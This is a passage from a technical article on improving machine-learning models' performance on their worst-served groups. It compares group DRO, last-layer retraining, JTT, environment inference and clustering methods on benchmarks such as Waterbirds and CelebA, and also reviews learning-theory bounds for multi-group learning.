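| CivilComments | 92.1 / 55.6 | 88.9 / 69.9 | 87.2 / 70.1 |
| MultiNLI | 82.8 / 65.9 | 81.4 / 77.7 | 82.1 / 74.7 |

Retraining the last layer matches group DRO except on MultiNLI, and it needs group labels only on the held-out set. The comparison slightly favours retraining on Waterbirds, because it trains the last layer on images from a validation set that is much better balanced than the training set, while group DRO uses that set only for tuning. But when the shortcut is very simple, the genuine feature is complex and the two always agree in training, the network may not learn the genuine feature well enough for a new last layer to use it.

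Later work found that retraining the last layer on held-out data sometimes helped even without balanced groups. Hill and colleagues tested this by varying the ratio of minority to majority examples in both the training set and the held-out set. Retraining clearly beat ordinary training only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. For a given ratio, it reached about the same worst-group accuracy as training the whole network on data with that ratio. The gain therefore comes from better balance, and retraining only the last layer achieves it with less compute.

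### Pretraining, and the position in 2026

The finding that larger models do worse on rare groups does not always hold for pretrained models. LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained image and text models of 3 to 101 million parameters. With suitable class balancing, larger models did better on the worst group, by up to 12 points among models that fitted all their training data and up to 40 among those that did not. With unsuitable balancing, increasing model size made no difference or reduced performance on that group. The worst case was CivilComments, where larger models trained with equal class sampling did much worse.

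The 40-point gain was on MultiNLI, which none of LaBonte and colleagues' models fitted completely. They take this as a sign that realistic language data keep models out of the regime where reweighting fails. But Sagawa and colleagues' BERT model got 99.9% of its MultiNLI training pairs right, and group DRO then gained less than a point, so reweighting can evidently fail even when the fit is slightly short of perfect.

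Group DRO remains a standard baseline. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) uses it to represent methods with full group labels, still with a pretrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and CelebA. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that it generally corrected models more strongly than last-layer retraining but took longer to train. Both methods had the same number of minority examples in that study, which may be why last-layer retraining did less well than in Kirichenko and colleagues' comparison. Two other types of method, RR-ClArC and CFKD, usually produced larger gains than either.

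The number of groups limits every method that relies on group labels. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) points out that each additional spurious attribute splits the groups further, leaving even fewer examples in the smallest ones. Two classes and five yes-or-no attributes make 64 groups, and some may have no examples.

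## Must the average fall? The trade-off argument examined

On Waterbirds, group DRO improved the worst group at some cost to average accuracy. Seo and Han (2024), in *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling*, call trade-offs of this kind inherent. The argument that the average has to fall has three premises:

1. The best predictions differ between regions.
2. No single model makes the best predictions in every region.
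3. Ordinary training has already found the model with the best average.

Therefore, any change that helps the worst region lowers the average.

The argument depends mainly on the third premise. If a model has the lowest average loss of all allowed models, no other allowed model can have a lower one. The first two premises explain why another model might still do better in the worst region. If one model were best in every region, it would also have the lowest average loss, and training would have produced it.

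The conclusion also holds only if that best model is unique. If several models tie for the best average, the trainer can choose the one that does best on the worst region without lowering the average. Such ties are common when a large network fits all its training data.

### Letting the model see the group

In the earlier two-group example, the correct answer is 0 for group A (90% of the data) and 1 for group B. The second premise holds there only because the model cannot tell the groups apart. If each input contained a clue that always revealed its group, one model could give the correct answer for both groups, and the conflict would end.

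An imperfect clue removes part of the conflict. If the clue is right for 90% of each group, ordinary training predicts about 0.01 when the clue points to A and 0.5 when the clue points to B. Group DRO predicts 0.1 and 0.9, respectively.

| Clue | Training | Loss on A | Loss on B | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | ordinary | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| None | group DRO | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
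| Right 90% of the time | ordinary | 0.025 | 0.323 | 0.055 |
| Right 90% of the time | group DRO | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Always right | either | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The increase in average loss from using group DRO falls from 0.16 without the clue to 0.035 with the imperfect one, and then to zero. With the imperfect clue, group DRO matches the average loss of ordinary training without a clue, and its worst-group loss is 0.09 instead of 0.81.

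### Four sources of conflict

A larger model can't resolve a conflict caused by missing information. If two people have identical records but different correct answers, every model has to give them the same prediction, so it will be wrong about at least one of them.

A different problem arises when a model has too little capacity to fit every group well. *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability* (Rothblum and Yona, 2021) describes a class of models that can only divide the inputs with a single flat boundary. Each of two groups has a boundary that separates its positive and negative examples almost perfectly, but the boundary that suits one group does badly on the other. If one group is much smaller, ordinary training can settle on the larger group's boundary. A larger model avoids this conflict if it can represent both boundaries and tell from the input which one to use.

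When data is limited, a suitable model exists, but there are too few examples to identify it. Waterbirds is mostly a case of this. The bird is visible in every picture, so a good enough model could be right on all four groups, but 56 waterbirds on land are too few to learn from reliably, and a larger model may memorize them. More pretraining data can help. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the same type of vision transformer after different kinds of pretraining. With ordinary training on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 49.4% after pretraining on 1.2 million labelled images, 69.9% after 14 million, and 82.7% after 3.6 billion Instagram photos with hashtags. But the amount of data isn't the only factor, since a transformer of the same type pretrained to match 2.3 billion images with their captions reached only 45.2%.

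Finally, training may stop before it reaches the best model, or the trainer may have tried too few settings to find it. The third premise is then false, and more compute or better tuning may improve the average and the worst region together. A larger model can make this problem worse if the compute budget stays the same, because each training step takes more compute.

### Competing with the best model for every group

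A branch of learning theory asks when one predictor can do nearly as well on every group as the best model for that group. Rothblum and Yona call the problem multi-group agnostic learning ("agnostic" because it does not assume that any model is perfect). For a collection of groups $\mathcal{G}$ and a benchmark class of models $\mathcal{H}$, the predictor $f$ must satisfy

$$L(f \mid g) \;\le\; \inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} L(h \mid g) + \varepsilon \qquad \text{for every } g \in \mathcal{G},$$

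where $L(f \mid g)$ is the average loss of $f$ on group $g$. In other words, its regret is at most $\varepsilon$ on every group. If the collection includes the whole population as a group, the average loss is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best in $\mathcal{H}$, so against this benchmark there is almost no trade-off.

This is possible because $f$ may lie outside $\mathcal{H}$. For groups that do not overlap, one can train a model on each and use whichever fits the input. Overlapping groups are harder, since an older patient at a particular clinic belongs to two groups whose best models may give different predictions. Tosh and Hsu (2021), in *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning*, handle them with a list of rules. The list starts with one model for everyone. If some model in $\mathcal{H}$ beats the current list on some group by more than a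 set margin, the algorithm adds a rule at the top of the list to use that model for members of that group. It repeats this until no model in $\mathcal{H}$ beats the list by more than that margin on any group.

Each new rule changes predictions only inside its group and lowers the loss there, so the average loss on the training data falls at every step, contrary to the trade-off argument. A rule can raise the loss in another group that overlaps with its own, and a later rule then has to correct this. The argument's third premise fails because the list is more flexible than the models in $\mathcal{H}$, so the best average in $\mathcal{H}$ is no longer the best available.

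The guarantee is still weak for small groups. For finite collections, a more complicated method by Tosh and Hsu achieves an excess loss of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\mathcal{H}|\,|\mathcal{G}|)}{n_g}},$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group. With a million models and 100 groups, and leaving out constants, this is about 0.04 for a group with 10,000 examples and 0.43 for a group with 100. Raising the number of groups to 10,000 only increases the first figure to 0.05. Having many groups therefore costs little, but having few examples of one costs as much as it would if that group were the only concern.

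The loss on a group also normally has to be an average over its members. Rothblum and Yona cite a counterexample, the average of the false positive and false negative rates, for which there may be no predictor that is good enough on every group. Finally, the rules have to recognize a group from the input. A hospital can look up a patient's age, but the Waterbirds groups depend on the kind of bird, which is what the model is trying to predict. The theory therefore removes the conflict between groups that can be recognized from the input, but applies much less to the standard benchmarks.

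The collection of groups can be infinite, such as every group that a small decision tree could pick out from patients' records. *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) proves that about $(d_G + d_H)/\varepsilon^2$ examples are enough for multi-group learning, and that under mild conditions no method can use fewer, apart from logarithmic factors. Here $d_G$ and $d_H$ are the VC dimensions of the groups and the models. The VC dimension measures a class's flexibility as the largest number of inputs it can label in every possible way.

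In this bound, $\varepsilon$ limits the excess loss multiplied by the group's share of the population. To keep the excess loss itself below $\varepsilon$ on every group with a share of at least $\gamma$, the algorithm needs $1/\gamma^2$ times as many examples, which is 10,000 times as many when $\gamma$ is 1%. If each input belongs to only a few groups and the algorithm can list them, the factor is $1/\gamma$, or 100 for the same $\gamma$.

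Okoroafor's algorithm also relies on a routine that searches for a group and a model together. Unless P = NP, such a search can be intractable even when searching for either alone is easy, so finding the group on which a model performs badly may be harder than improving the model for that group.

### The cost of extra groups in data

Multi-distribution learning is the study of how many examples it takes to solve the group DRO problem. The learner must find a predictor whose highest loss over $k$ distributions is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest that any model in the class can achieve. For one distribution and a class of VC dimension $d$, this takes about $d/\varepsilon^2$ examples. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023) proved in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* that about $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2$ are enough for $k$ distributions, which matches a known lower bound. Leaving out constants and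 logarithms, setting $d = 1{,}000$, $k = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ gives 101,000 examples for all ten distributions, compared with 100,000 for one and a million for ten learned separately.

*The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (2023), which reached nearly the same bound at about the same time, concludes that learning from many distributions is no harder than learning from one. This holds only if the learner can request more examples from whichever distribution it is doing badly on, which was not possible for the 56 waterbirds on land. It also requires allowing the output to be a randomized predictor, which picks one of several models for each prediction. Zhang and colleagues show that if the output must be a single fixed model from the class, some problems need about $dk/\varepsilon^2$ examples, as many as learning each distribution separately.

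Label noise weakens the result further. Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, consider labels that are wrong with at most some fixed probability below one half, where the same classifier is best for every distribution. A single distribution then takes only about $d/\varepsilon$ examples, but $k$ distributions can take

$$\frac{d}{\varepsilon} + k \cdot \min\left\{\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2},\, \frac{d}{\varepsilon}\right\}.$$

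With $d = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this is 100,000 examples for one distribution and 1.1 million for a hundred. The extra million examples are needed to check whether a classifier is good enough on each distribution, which for a noisy distribution means distinguishing an error rate of, say, 25% from one of 26%.

Training may typically need fewer samples than it does in the worst case. *Beyond Minimax Rates in Group Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Nguyen, Mehta and Guzmán, 2025) shows that if only a few groups are ever clearly worse than the rest, the main part of the sample requirement grows with the number of those groups rather than the total number of groups.

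These bounds concern the number of examples needed to reach the worst-case optimum. They don't guarantee that average performance there will match that of ordinary training. In the two-group example without a clue, a learner that predicts 0.5 has reached the worst-case optimum, but its average loss is higher than that of ordinary training. The bounds also assume that the learner can find the best-fitting model in the class, which is hard to guarantee for neural networks. Even for a single neuron, the efficient algorithm in *Robust Learning of A Group DRO Neuron* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) is guaranteed only to come within a constant factor of the best.

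### Twenty algorithms on twelve datasets

SubpopBench, a benchmark by Yang and colleagues, is the largest practical test of the algorithms. It compares 20 algorithms on 12 datasets: six of images, two of text and four of medical records or X-rays. For each algorithm and dataset, the team tried 16 random combinations of settings and ran the best one three times.

The datasets are sorted by four kinds of shift. In a spurious correlation, an attribute predicts the label in training but not in the test. In class imbalance, some labels are rare in training, and in attribute imbalance, some attributes are. In the fourth kind, an attribute never appears in training. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent for four of the datasets when no group labels are available. Without those labels, group DRO treats each class as a group.

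| Dataset | Kinds of shift | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | spurious correlation, class imbalance | 57.6 | 68.3 | 73.7 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | class and attribute imbalance | 41.7 | 74.7 | 75.8 |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | attribute imbalance | 68.6 | 67.4 | 67.1 |
| ImageNetBG (changed backgrounds) | unseen attributes | 76.8 | 76.4 | 74.4 |

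The algorithms helped with spurious correlations and class imbalance, but made little difference to attribute imbalance and none to unseen attributes. This is partly to be expected of methods that use only class labels. But the pattern was similar when they used group labels, although those labels helped group DRO a good deal.

To find out why, Yang and colleagues split each network into its last layer and its earlier layers, and balanced the data for one part at a time. Balancing the last layer's data raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points under spurious correlations and 11.9 under class imbalance, but did not help under attribute imbalance. Balancing the earlier layers' data raised accuracy by 1.1 points under attribute imbalance and slightly lowered it under the other shifts. The features learned in ordinary training are therefore good enough for some shifts but not all.

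The choice of when to stop training mattered as much as the algorithm. Stopping at the highest worst-class accuracy, which needs no group labels, lowered worst-group accuracy by 2.4 points on average compared with the best possible stopping point. Stopping at the highest average accuracy lowered it by 10.2 points on average, and by 30.9 on CheXpert.

The benchmark's overall averages call for some caution because its tables give conflicting figures for three of the datasets. For one set of clinical notes, the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training is 80.4% in the summary and 24.2% in the detailed results.

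Yang and colleagues call the conflict between worst-group accuracy and worst-case precision a fundamental trade-off. CheXpert shows how it arises:

| | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 88.6 | 79.2 |
| Worst-group accuracy | 41.7 | 74.7 |
| Worst-case precision | 42.3 | 28.6 |
| Ranking quality (AUROC) | 85.4 | 86.2 |
| Calibration error | 5.0 | 21.3 |

About 10% of the images belong to the rarer class. The reported accuracies imply that, in a set of 1,000 images with 100 from that class, ordinary training correctly identifies about 47 of the 100 and wrongly labels about 61 other images as the rarer class. Group DRO correctly identifies about 79 but wrongly labels about 187. It finds more of the rarer class by predicting it far more often, and a larger share of those predictions are wrong. The AUROC is the chance that the model gives a random image from the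 rarer class a higher score than a random image from the other class. It hardly changed, which suggests that group DRO mostly lowered the threshold for predicting the rarer class and did not become much better at telling the classes apart.

Calling the trade-off fundamental overstates it. On Waterbirds, with group labels available, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 69.1% to 78.6% and worst-case precision from 60.7% to 70.9%. LISA, which trains on blends of images, raised them to 88.7% and 79.5%. Average accuracy also rose, from 84.1% to 88.8% with group DRO and 92.8% with LISA. However, that average is over the evenly split test set, which gives the rare groups far more weight than the training mix does, and whether the average falls can depend on which mix is used.

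### Larger models and better baselines

The third premise looks weakest in recent comparisons that tune ordinary training carefully. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) used more than 10,000 GPU hours on seven image datasets, most of them with demographic groups. They picked the ordinary model that came closest to the best accuracy seen on each group, then checked whether each method for reducing group differences improved results for both groups, helped one at the other's expense, or made both worse.

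Group DRO improved both groups on one dataset, improved one group but worsened the other on another, and made both worse on the remaining five. On validation data, retraining the last layer seemed to improve both groups on all seven datasets, but on test data it did so on only two. The only method that improved both on all seven was RandAugment, which randomly distorts the training images and was not designed with groups in mind. Some of its gains were tiny, such as on CelebA (here with wavy hair as the target), where both average and worst-group accuracy rose by less than 0.2 points. On Fitz17k, a set of skin images, average AUROC rose by 1.6 points and worst-group AUROC by 1.8.

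A trade-off may still exist at the true optimum, but these results show that a well-tuned model may not have reached it. Tan and colleagues also found that many methods improved both average and worst-group performance on Waterbirds, but that this was harder on the demographic datasets. A method's success at removing the effect of a misleading background may therefore be weak evidence of how it will handle differences between groups of people.

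They also tested vision-language models with 4 to 109 billion parameters, all released by early 2025, without further training. The figures are average and worst-group accuracy in per cent over several of the datasets.

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 (7 and 34 billion) | 68.2 / 66.1 | 70.8 / 66.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7 and 72 billion) | 77.4 / 75.7 | 78.4 / 76.3 |
| Gemma 3 (4 and 27 billion) | 67.3 / 61.6 | 75.8 / 74.4 |
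| Llama 3.2 (11 and 90 billion) | 74.5 / 69.3 | 76.0 / 70.5 |

Tan and colleagues stress that increasing model size did not reliably close the gap between groups, which widened in three of the four model families. But the worst group did better in the larger model in all four. For someone who cares about how well the worst-off group is served, that is an improvement without a trade-off, even if the other group gained more. The trend is not smooth, since the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model did worse than the 7-billion one on both measures.

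### Drawing the frontier

A better way to compare methods is to plot many models, with average performance on one axis and worst-region performance on the other. A model is on the frontier if no other model is at least as good on both and better on one. In the two-group example without a clue, the frontier consists of the predictions from $t = 0.1$ to $t = 0.5$. Any prediction outside that range is worse on both measures than one end of the range.

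Each further improvement for the worst group raises the average loss by more than the one before. Moving from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts the worst-group loss from 0.81 to 0.64 and raises the average loss from 0.09 to 0.10. Moving from 0.4 to 0.5 cuts the worst-group loss from 0.36 to 0.25 and raises the average loss from 0.18 to 0.25. The early steps raise the average loss less because its curve is flat at its lowest point. So even where all three premises hold, a small step towards the worst group usually raises the average loss very little, and most of the increase comes from the later steps.

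One way to trace the curve for a real model is to train repeatedly with different weights on the groups. But as *Controllable Pareto Trade-off between Fairness and Accuracy* (2025) points out, this can miss parts of the frontier, such as the compromise model in the earlier three-model example.

Seo and Han's method needs no retraining. They multiply a trained classifier's score for each class by a constant before picking the class with the highest score, and vary the constants. With two classes this is the same as moving the threshold. Each setting gives one point on the plot, and a validation set with group labels shows which setting to use for a given goal. They summarize the curve by its "robust coverage", the area under the frontier:

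$$\int_0^1 \max_s \big\{ \text{worst-group accuracy}(s) : \text{average accuracy}(s) \ge c \big\}\, dc,$$

where $s$ stands for the constants. The table gives their results on CelebA in per cent. JTT is a method that trains a second model with extra weight on the examples that a first one got wrong.

| Method | Worst group, as trained | Worst group, after rescaling | Robust coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
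| Ordinary training | 34.5 | 82.8 | 83.0 |
| JTT | 75.1 | 82.9 | 77.3 |
| Group DRO | 88.4 | 89.7 | 87.3 |

As trained, JTT is 40 points better than ordinary training on the worst group. After rescaling, the two are level, and ordinary training has the better frontier. Group DRO keeps a real advantage of about 4 points of coverage, compared with a 54-point gap as trained. Most of the as-trained differences came from where each method happened to stop on its trade-off curve.

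Rescaling works well on CelebA because the weakest group, blond men, belongs to the rarer class. It should help less on Waterbirds, where the two rare groups belong to different classes, so raising one class's score helps one group and hurts the other. Robust coverage is also a flawed summary because it gives average accuracies of 20% or 50%, which nobody would accept, as much weight as high ones.

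Even a full curve can mislead if its points are noisy. The worst-group score is the lowest of several estimates, and researchers usually report it for the best of many models. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) examines this problem in language models that classify text, searching for better prompts instead of changing the model. On CivilComments, the selected prompt's worst-group gain was no larger than chance could produce. On a multilingual toxicity task, the worst-group score instead hid an improvement in Amharic because a different group had become the lowest-scoring one. None of the four gains on particular groups carried over to either of two other models. The paper recommends reporting how large a gain selection alone would produce, how much the initially worst group improved, and whether the gain holds on another model.

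## Unknown groups: finding weak regions without labels

Most of the methods so far need someone to define the groups and label examples by group, at least in a held-out set. Often nobody has thought of the group on which the model fails. Labelling is also expensive. For a toxic-comment detector, annotators would have to record every identity that each comment mentions. The alternative is to look for weak regions using only the inputs, the correct answers and the behaviour of a trained model.

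Finding weak regions without group labels requires an assumption about what sets them apart. An example with a high loss may belong to a neglected minority, in which case it should get more weight, or it may have a wrong label, in which case it should get less. It may also simply be hard, and then the weight may make no difference. In the Waterbirds training set, 240 of the 4,795 images show a bird on the "wrong" background. If the task had been to name the background and annotators had got 5% of the labels wrong, the dataset could be identical, but those 240 images would be labelling errors. Giving them more weight helps if the task is to name the bird and does harm if it is to name the background, and no algorithm can tell from the data alone which task was meant.

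### Upweighting a first model's errors

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, assume that a briefly trained model learns the shortcut and misclassifies the examples that the shortcut does not fit. Their method, JTT, has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary model for a limited number of passes over the data.
2. Collect the training examples that it gets wrong.
3. Train a second model from scratch on a dataset that repeats each of those examples many times and includes every other example once.

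Training of the first model has to stop early, because a model that fits all its training data leaves no errors to collect. On Waterbirds, 40 to 60 passes through the data worked well, and fewer or more passes lowered accuracy on the worst group.

The reported shares imply that the error set for Waterbirds had about 257 images. It included 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land and about 69 landbirds on water, but only about four of the 3,498 landbirds on land. About 136 images, more than half the set, were waterbirds on water, which fit the shortcut but belong to the rarer class. When Liu and colleagues removed these from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%, so some of JTT's gain comes from balancing the classes. Swapping each image in the original error set for a random one from the same group barely changed worst-group accuracy, which was 86.0%.

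The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. Group DRO had group labels for the training data, and the other methods did not.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 57.4 |
| CVaR | 75.9 | 64.4 | 68.0 | 60.5 |
| JTT | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

On average, JTT closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO. Its average accuracy was 4.2 points below that of the best method on each dataset. It helped least on MultiNLI, where the worst group made up 2.2% of the first model's errors and 1.0% of the training data, so an error was only weak evidence of group membership. Seo and Han's rescaling of the class scores removed JTT's lead on CelebA.

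*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* gives a formula for how informative the errors are when there are two classes. Let $\rho$ be the share of examples that the shortcut fits, and let $\epsilon$ be the share of predictions on which the first model departs from the shortcut. The minority's share of the errors is then

$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho + (1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}.$$

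With $\rho = 95\%$ and $\epsilon = 2\%$, this is 72%. If the first model departs from the shortcut 10% of the time, it drops to 32%. A better first model can therefore be worse at detecting minority examples. The formula also holds only if the labels are correct. If a random 5% are wrong, even a model that follows the shortcut perfectly will misclassify as many mislabelled majority examples as genuine minority ones.

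The same paper also builds a tree from the model's errors. After a first round of training, the method splits each class into an easy branch and a hard branch, based on whether the model classified each example correctly, and gives each branch its own output. It can then repeat the split. The hard branches contained 82% of the landbirds on water and 73% of the blond men in CelebA. Because the branches remain in the finished model, a user can see which branch the model assigned an input to.

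### Splitting the data where a model's regularities break

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, look for a split of the whole dataset instead of a list of errors. Their method, EIIL, builds on invariant learning, which trains a model on several subsets of the data, called environments, and looks for features that have the same relation to the answer in all of them. With $\Phi(x)$ for the features that a model extracts from the input $x$, the condition for two environments $e_1$ and $e_2$ is

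$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x) = h,\, e_1] = \mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x) = h,\, e_2] \quad \text{for every } h.$$

Normally someone supplies the environments, but EIIL infers them. It takes a fixed reference model, usually an ordinary one, and searches for the two environments that most violate the invariance condition. If the reference model looks only at the background, a split could put the images whose bird and background match in one environment and the rest in the other. Water would then always appear with a waterbird in the first environment and with a landbird in the second. Creager and colleagues prove that no other split violates the condition more.

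The search gives each training example a probability of belonging to each environment and adjusts these probabilities by gradient ascent. It measures the violation by how steeply an environment's loss would change if all the model's outputs were scaled up or down slightly. Scaling them up makes predictions more confident, which would lower the loss where the shortcut holds and raise it where the shortcut fails. A new model then trains from scratch on the two environments, using invariant learning or group DRO.

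On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy by 18 points over ordinary training. On a dataset of coloured digits, the inferred environments worked better than the supplied ones, which differed less in how well colour predicted the label. *Discovering Latent Groups* lists EIIL's worst-group accuracies as 87.3% on Waterbirds and 81.3% on CelebA, almost the same as JTT's.

The proof requires a reference model that relies only on the shortcut. Ordinary training nearly produced one on the coloured digits. On Waterbirds it produced a model that used both bird and background, so the proof did not apply, although the method still worked. If the reference model has already learned the right feature, its remaining errors are mostly on hard or mislabelled examples. The search still returns the most extreme split it can find, which would probably separate those examples from the rest.

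### Clustering internal features

Another family of methods assumes that hidden groups form separate clusters in a network's internal features. GEORGE, an early example described in *Discovering Latent Groups*, clusters the features of an ordinary model and passes the clusters to group DRO as if they were labelled groups.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, work out when such a separation exists. In their model of the data, the label $y$ and the shortcut $a$ are each 1 or −1, and they agree with probability $\rho$. An example's features are $(Ba,\, y,\, \text{noise})$, where $B$ is the strength of the shortcut relative to the genuine feature. The centre of a class is the average of its examples, $((2\rho-1)By,\, y,\, 0)$. A minority example, with $a = -y$, lies closer to the centre of the other class than to its own exactly when

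$$(2\rho - 1)\,B^2 > 1.$$

Majority examples always lie closer to their own centre. The shortcut needs to be only slightly stronger than the genuine feature ($B > 1.05$) when $\rho$ is 95%, but more than twice as strong ($B > 2.2$) when $\rho$ is 60%.

Li and colleagues' method treats the examples that lie closer to the wrong centre as the minority. It averages the minority and majority centres with equal weight, rescales the features to pull each class towards its new centre, and fine-tunes the classifier. If a class has no minority examples, the method leaves it unchanged, so unlike EIIL it doesn't always produce a minority group. But a landbird labelled "waterbird" also lies close to the wrong centre, so the method can still mistake mislabelled examples for minority ones.

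Li and colleagues argue that their assumption is safer than the common assumption that shortcuts are the simplest features. In images of coloured digits, the common assumption would treat colour as the shortcut, which is wrong if the task is to name the colour rather than read the digit. Their own assumption has a similar limit, since it treats the strongest feature as the shortcut whenever some examples conflict with that feature.

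*ProME*, from August 2026, uses distances of this kind during training. It measures how much closer each example is to the centre of its own class than to the centre of any other, splits the training set at the median of this margin, and trains the model to learn features that work equally well in both halves. Using the median avoids having to guess the size of the minority, but the split is coarse. On Waterbirds, the low-margin half has about 2,400 images, so even if it contained all 240 minority images, their share would only double from 5% to 10%.

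ProME saves several versions of the network during training, refits the last layer of each on group-balanced validation data and keeps the version with the best worst-group accuracy. The refitting and selection both use group labels on the validation data. ProME's worst-group accuracy averaged 87.0% across its benchmarks, compared with 83.9% for the best earlier method with the same access to labels.

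### Worst cases over all large enough groups

Hashimoto and colleagues protect groups without identifying them. They assume only that every group worth protecting makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the data, and they minimize the worst-case loss over a set of distributions that includes all such groups. CVaR would also do this, but they chose a chi-square ball, which did better than other divergence balls in their tests. They prove that a radius of $(1/\alpha - 1)^2$ is large enough when the divergence is defined without a factor of one half. For groups that make up 10% of the data, this radius is 81, which is overly cautious because 9 would be enough.

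This bound, like the one from CVaR, can be loose. If a group with a low average loss has a few members with very high losses, training focuses more on those members and less on the group with the highest average loss.

The method also addresses the feedback loop that drives badly served users out of the data. If the worst-case loss is low enough in one round, enough of a group's users stay to keep its share above $\alpha$ in the next. In the simulation where one group almost vanished under ordinary retraining, DRO kept accuracy at about 80%.

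Hashimoto and colleagues also tested the method on people. They trained simple autocomplete systems on 366,361 tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, mixed in five proportions. Crowdworkers retyped ten tweets from one of the two dialects with the help of one system, then rated it and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers used the 1,000 responses to simulate how the user base would change over time. For the minority dialect, DRO raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share of users who stayed from 70% to 85%, with a slight drop for the majority. The crowdworkers were copying tweets that were not necessarily in their own dialect, so their ratings are limited evidence about real speakers.

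The approach has done less for neural-network classifiers. In the table above, CVaR helped substantially on CelebA but gained at most about three points on the other datasets. Liu and colleagues found that on Waterbirds, with the best $\alpha$ of 20%, waterbirds on land made up between 1% and 10% of the worst fifth during training, compared with 19% of JTT's error set. At times, only about 20% of all waterbirds on land were in the worst fifth. CVaR reselects its examples at every step, so the weight can move away from a group before the model has learned it properly. When Liu and colleagues recomputed JTT's error set every 10 passes, its worst-group accuracy fell to 77.1%, but recomputing it every 50 passes did no harm (88.6%).

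Hashimoto and colleagues warn that noisy examples can look like a minority, a problem DORO tries to solve by dropping the examples with the highest losses. They also advise against using their method for decisions about loans, criminal justice or admissions, because the examples it protects may not match the groups that have suffered discrimination.

### Fragile predictions after training

Methods based on errors need a model that has not yet fitted all its training data. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, proposes a test for models that have. It assumes that the network handles the majority with one shared rule but has memorized minority examples one by one, which makes its predictions on them fragile. The test blurs each training image and flags the image if the predicted class changes. It needs no stopping time or threshold.

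On Waterbirds, it flagged 70.7% of landbirds on water and 69.6% of waterbirds on land, but only 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Of the 462 flagged images, 169 belonged to the two minority groups. Kumar then split each class into flagged and unflagged images and retrained the network, sampling the four resulting groups equally often.

| Training on Waterbirds | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
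|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.8% | 57.3% |
| Balanced by flags | 88.9% | 80.8% |
| Balanced by true groups | 92.3% | 85.8% |

The false alarms did limited damage. These flag rates imply that waterbirds on land rose from 1.2% to about 13% of the sampled images, compared with 25% under true labels.

This is one run on one dataset, and Kumar did not compare the method with others or try other amounts of blur. The baseline is also weak. Idrissi and colleagues reached 85.5% on Waterbirds with ordinary training, though they used group labels to choose its settings. The flags also have another possible explanation. Strong blur removes the details of a bird and leaves the colour of the background, so a model that uses both will switch to the class associated with the background. If the shortcut were a fine detail, such as a small watermark, the same blur would remove it and might flag the majority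 instead. Choosing a perturbation may therefore involve guessing what the shortcut looks like.

### Group labels for choosing settings

A method that trains without group labels may still need them to choose its settings. Liu and colleagues tuned three such methods twice, once for average accuracy on the validation set and once for worst-group accuracy. One, Learning from Failure (LfF), trains a deliberately biased model alongside the main one and upweights the examples on which the biased model does poorly. The figures are worst-group accuracy in per cent on the test set.

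| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | 62.0 | 75.9 | 36.1 | 64.4 |
| LfF | 44.1 | 78.0 | 24.4 | 77.2 |
| JTT | 62.5 | 86.7 | 40.6 | 81.1 |

When tuned without group labels, all three methods did worse than ordinary training tuned with those labels, which scored 72.6% and 47.2%. Tuning for average accuracy tended to select weaker regularization and longer training, which let the network memorize the rare examples.

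JTT needs few labels for tuning. With a tenth of the Waterbirds validation set, 119 images, it reached 86.9%, although with a twentieth it dropped to 76.0%. But the full validation set has unusually many examples of the weak group, with 133 waterbirds on land compared with 56 in the training set. More importantly, someone has to know that the background is the attribute to label. These experiments show that few labels are enough once the weak group is known, but discovering that group is much harder.

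Some substitutes for worst-group accuracy need no group labels. One is worst-class accuracy, which worked nearly as well in the benchmark by Yang and colleagues. The tree method in *Discovering Latent Groups* uses another, the lowest validation accuracy among its early branches, to decide when to stop splitting. This figure closely followed true worst-group accuracy on the paper's benchmarks. Both substitutes depend on the weak group standing out in the classes or branches they measure.

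### What class balancing achieves alone

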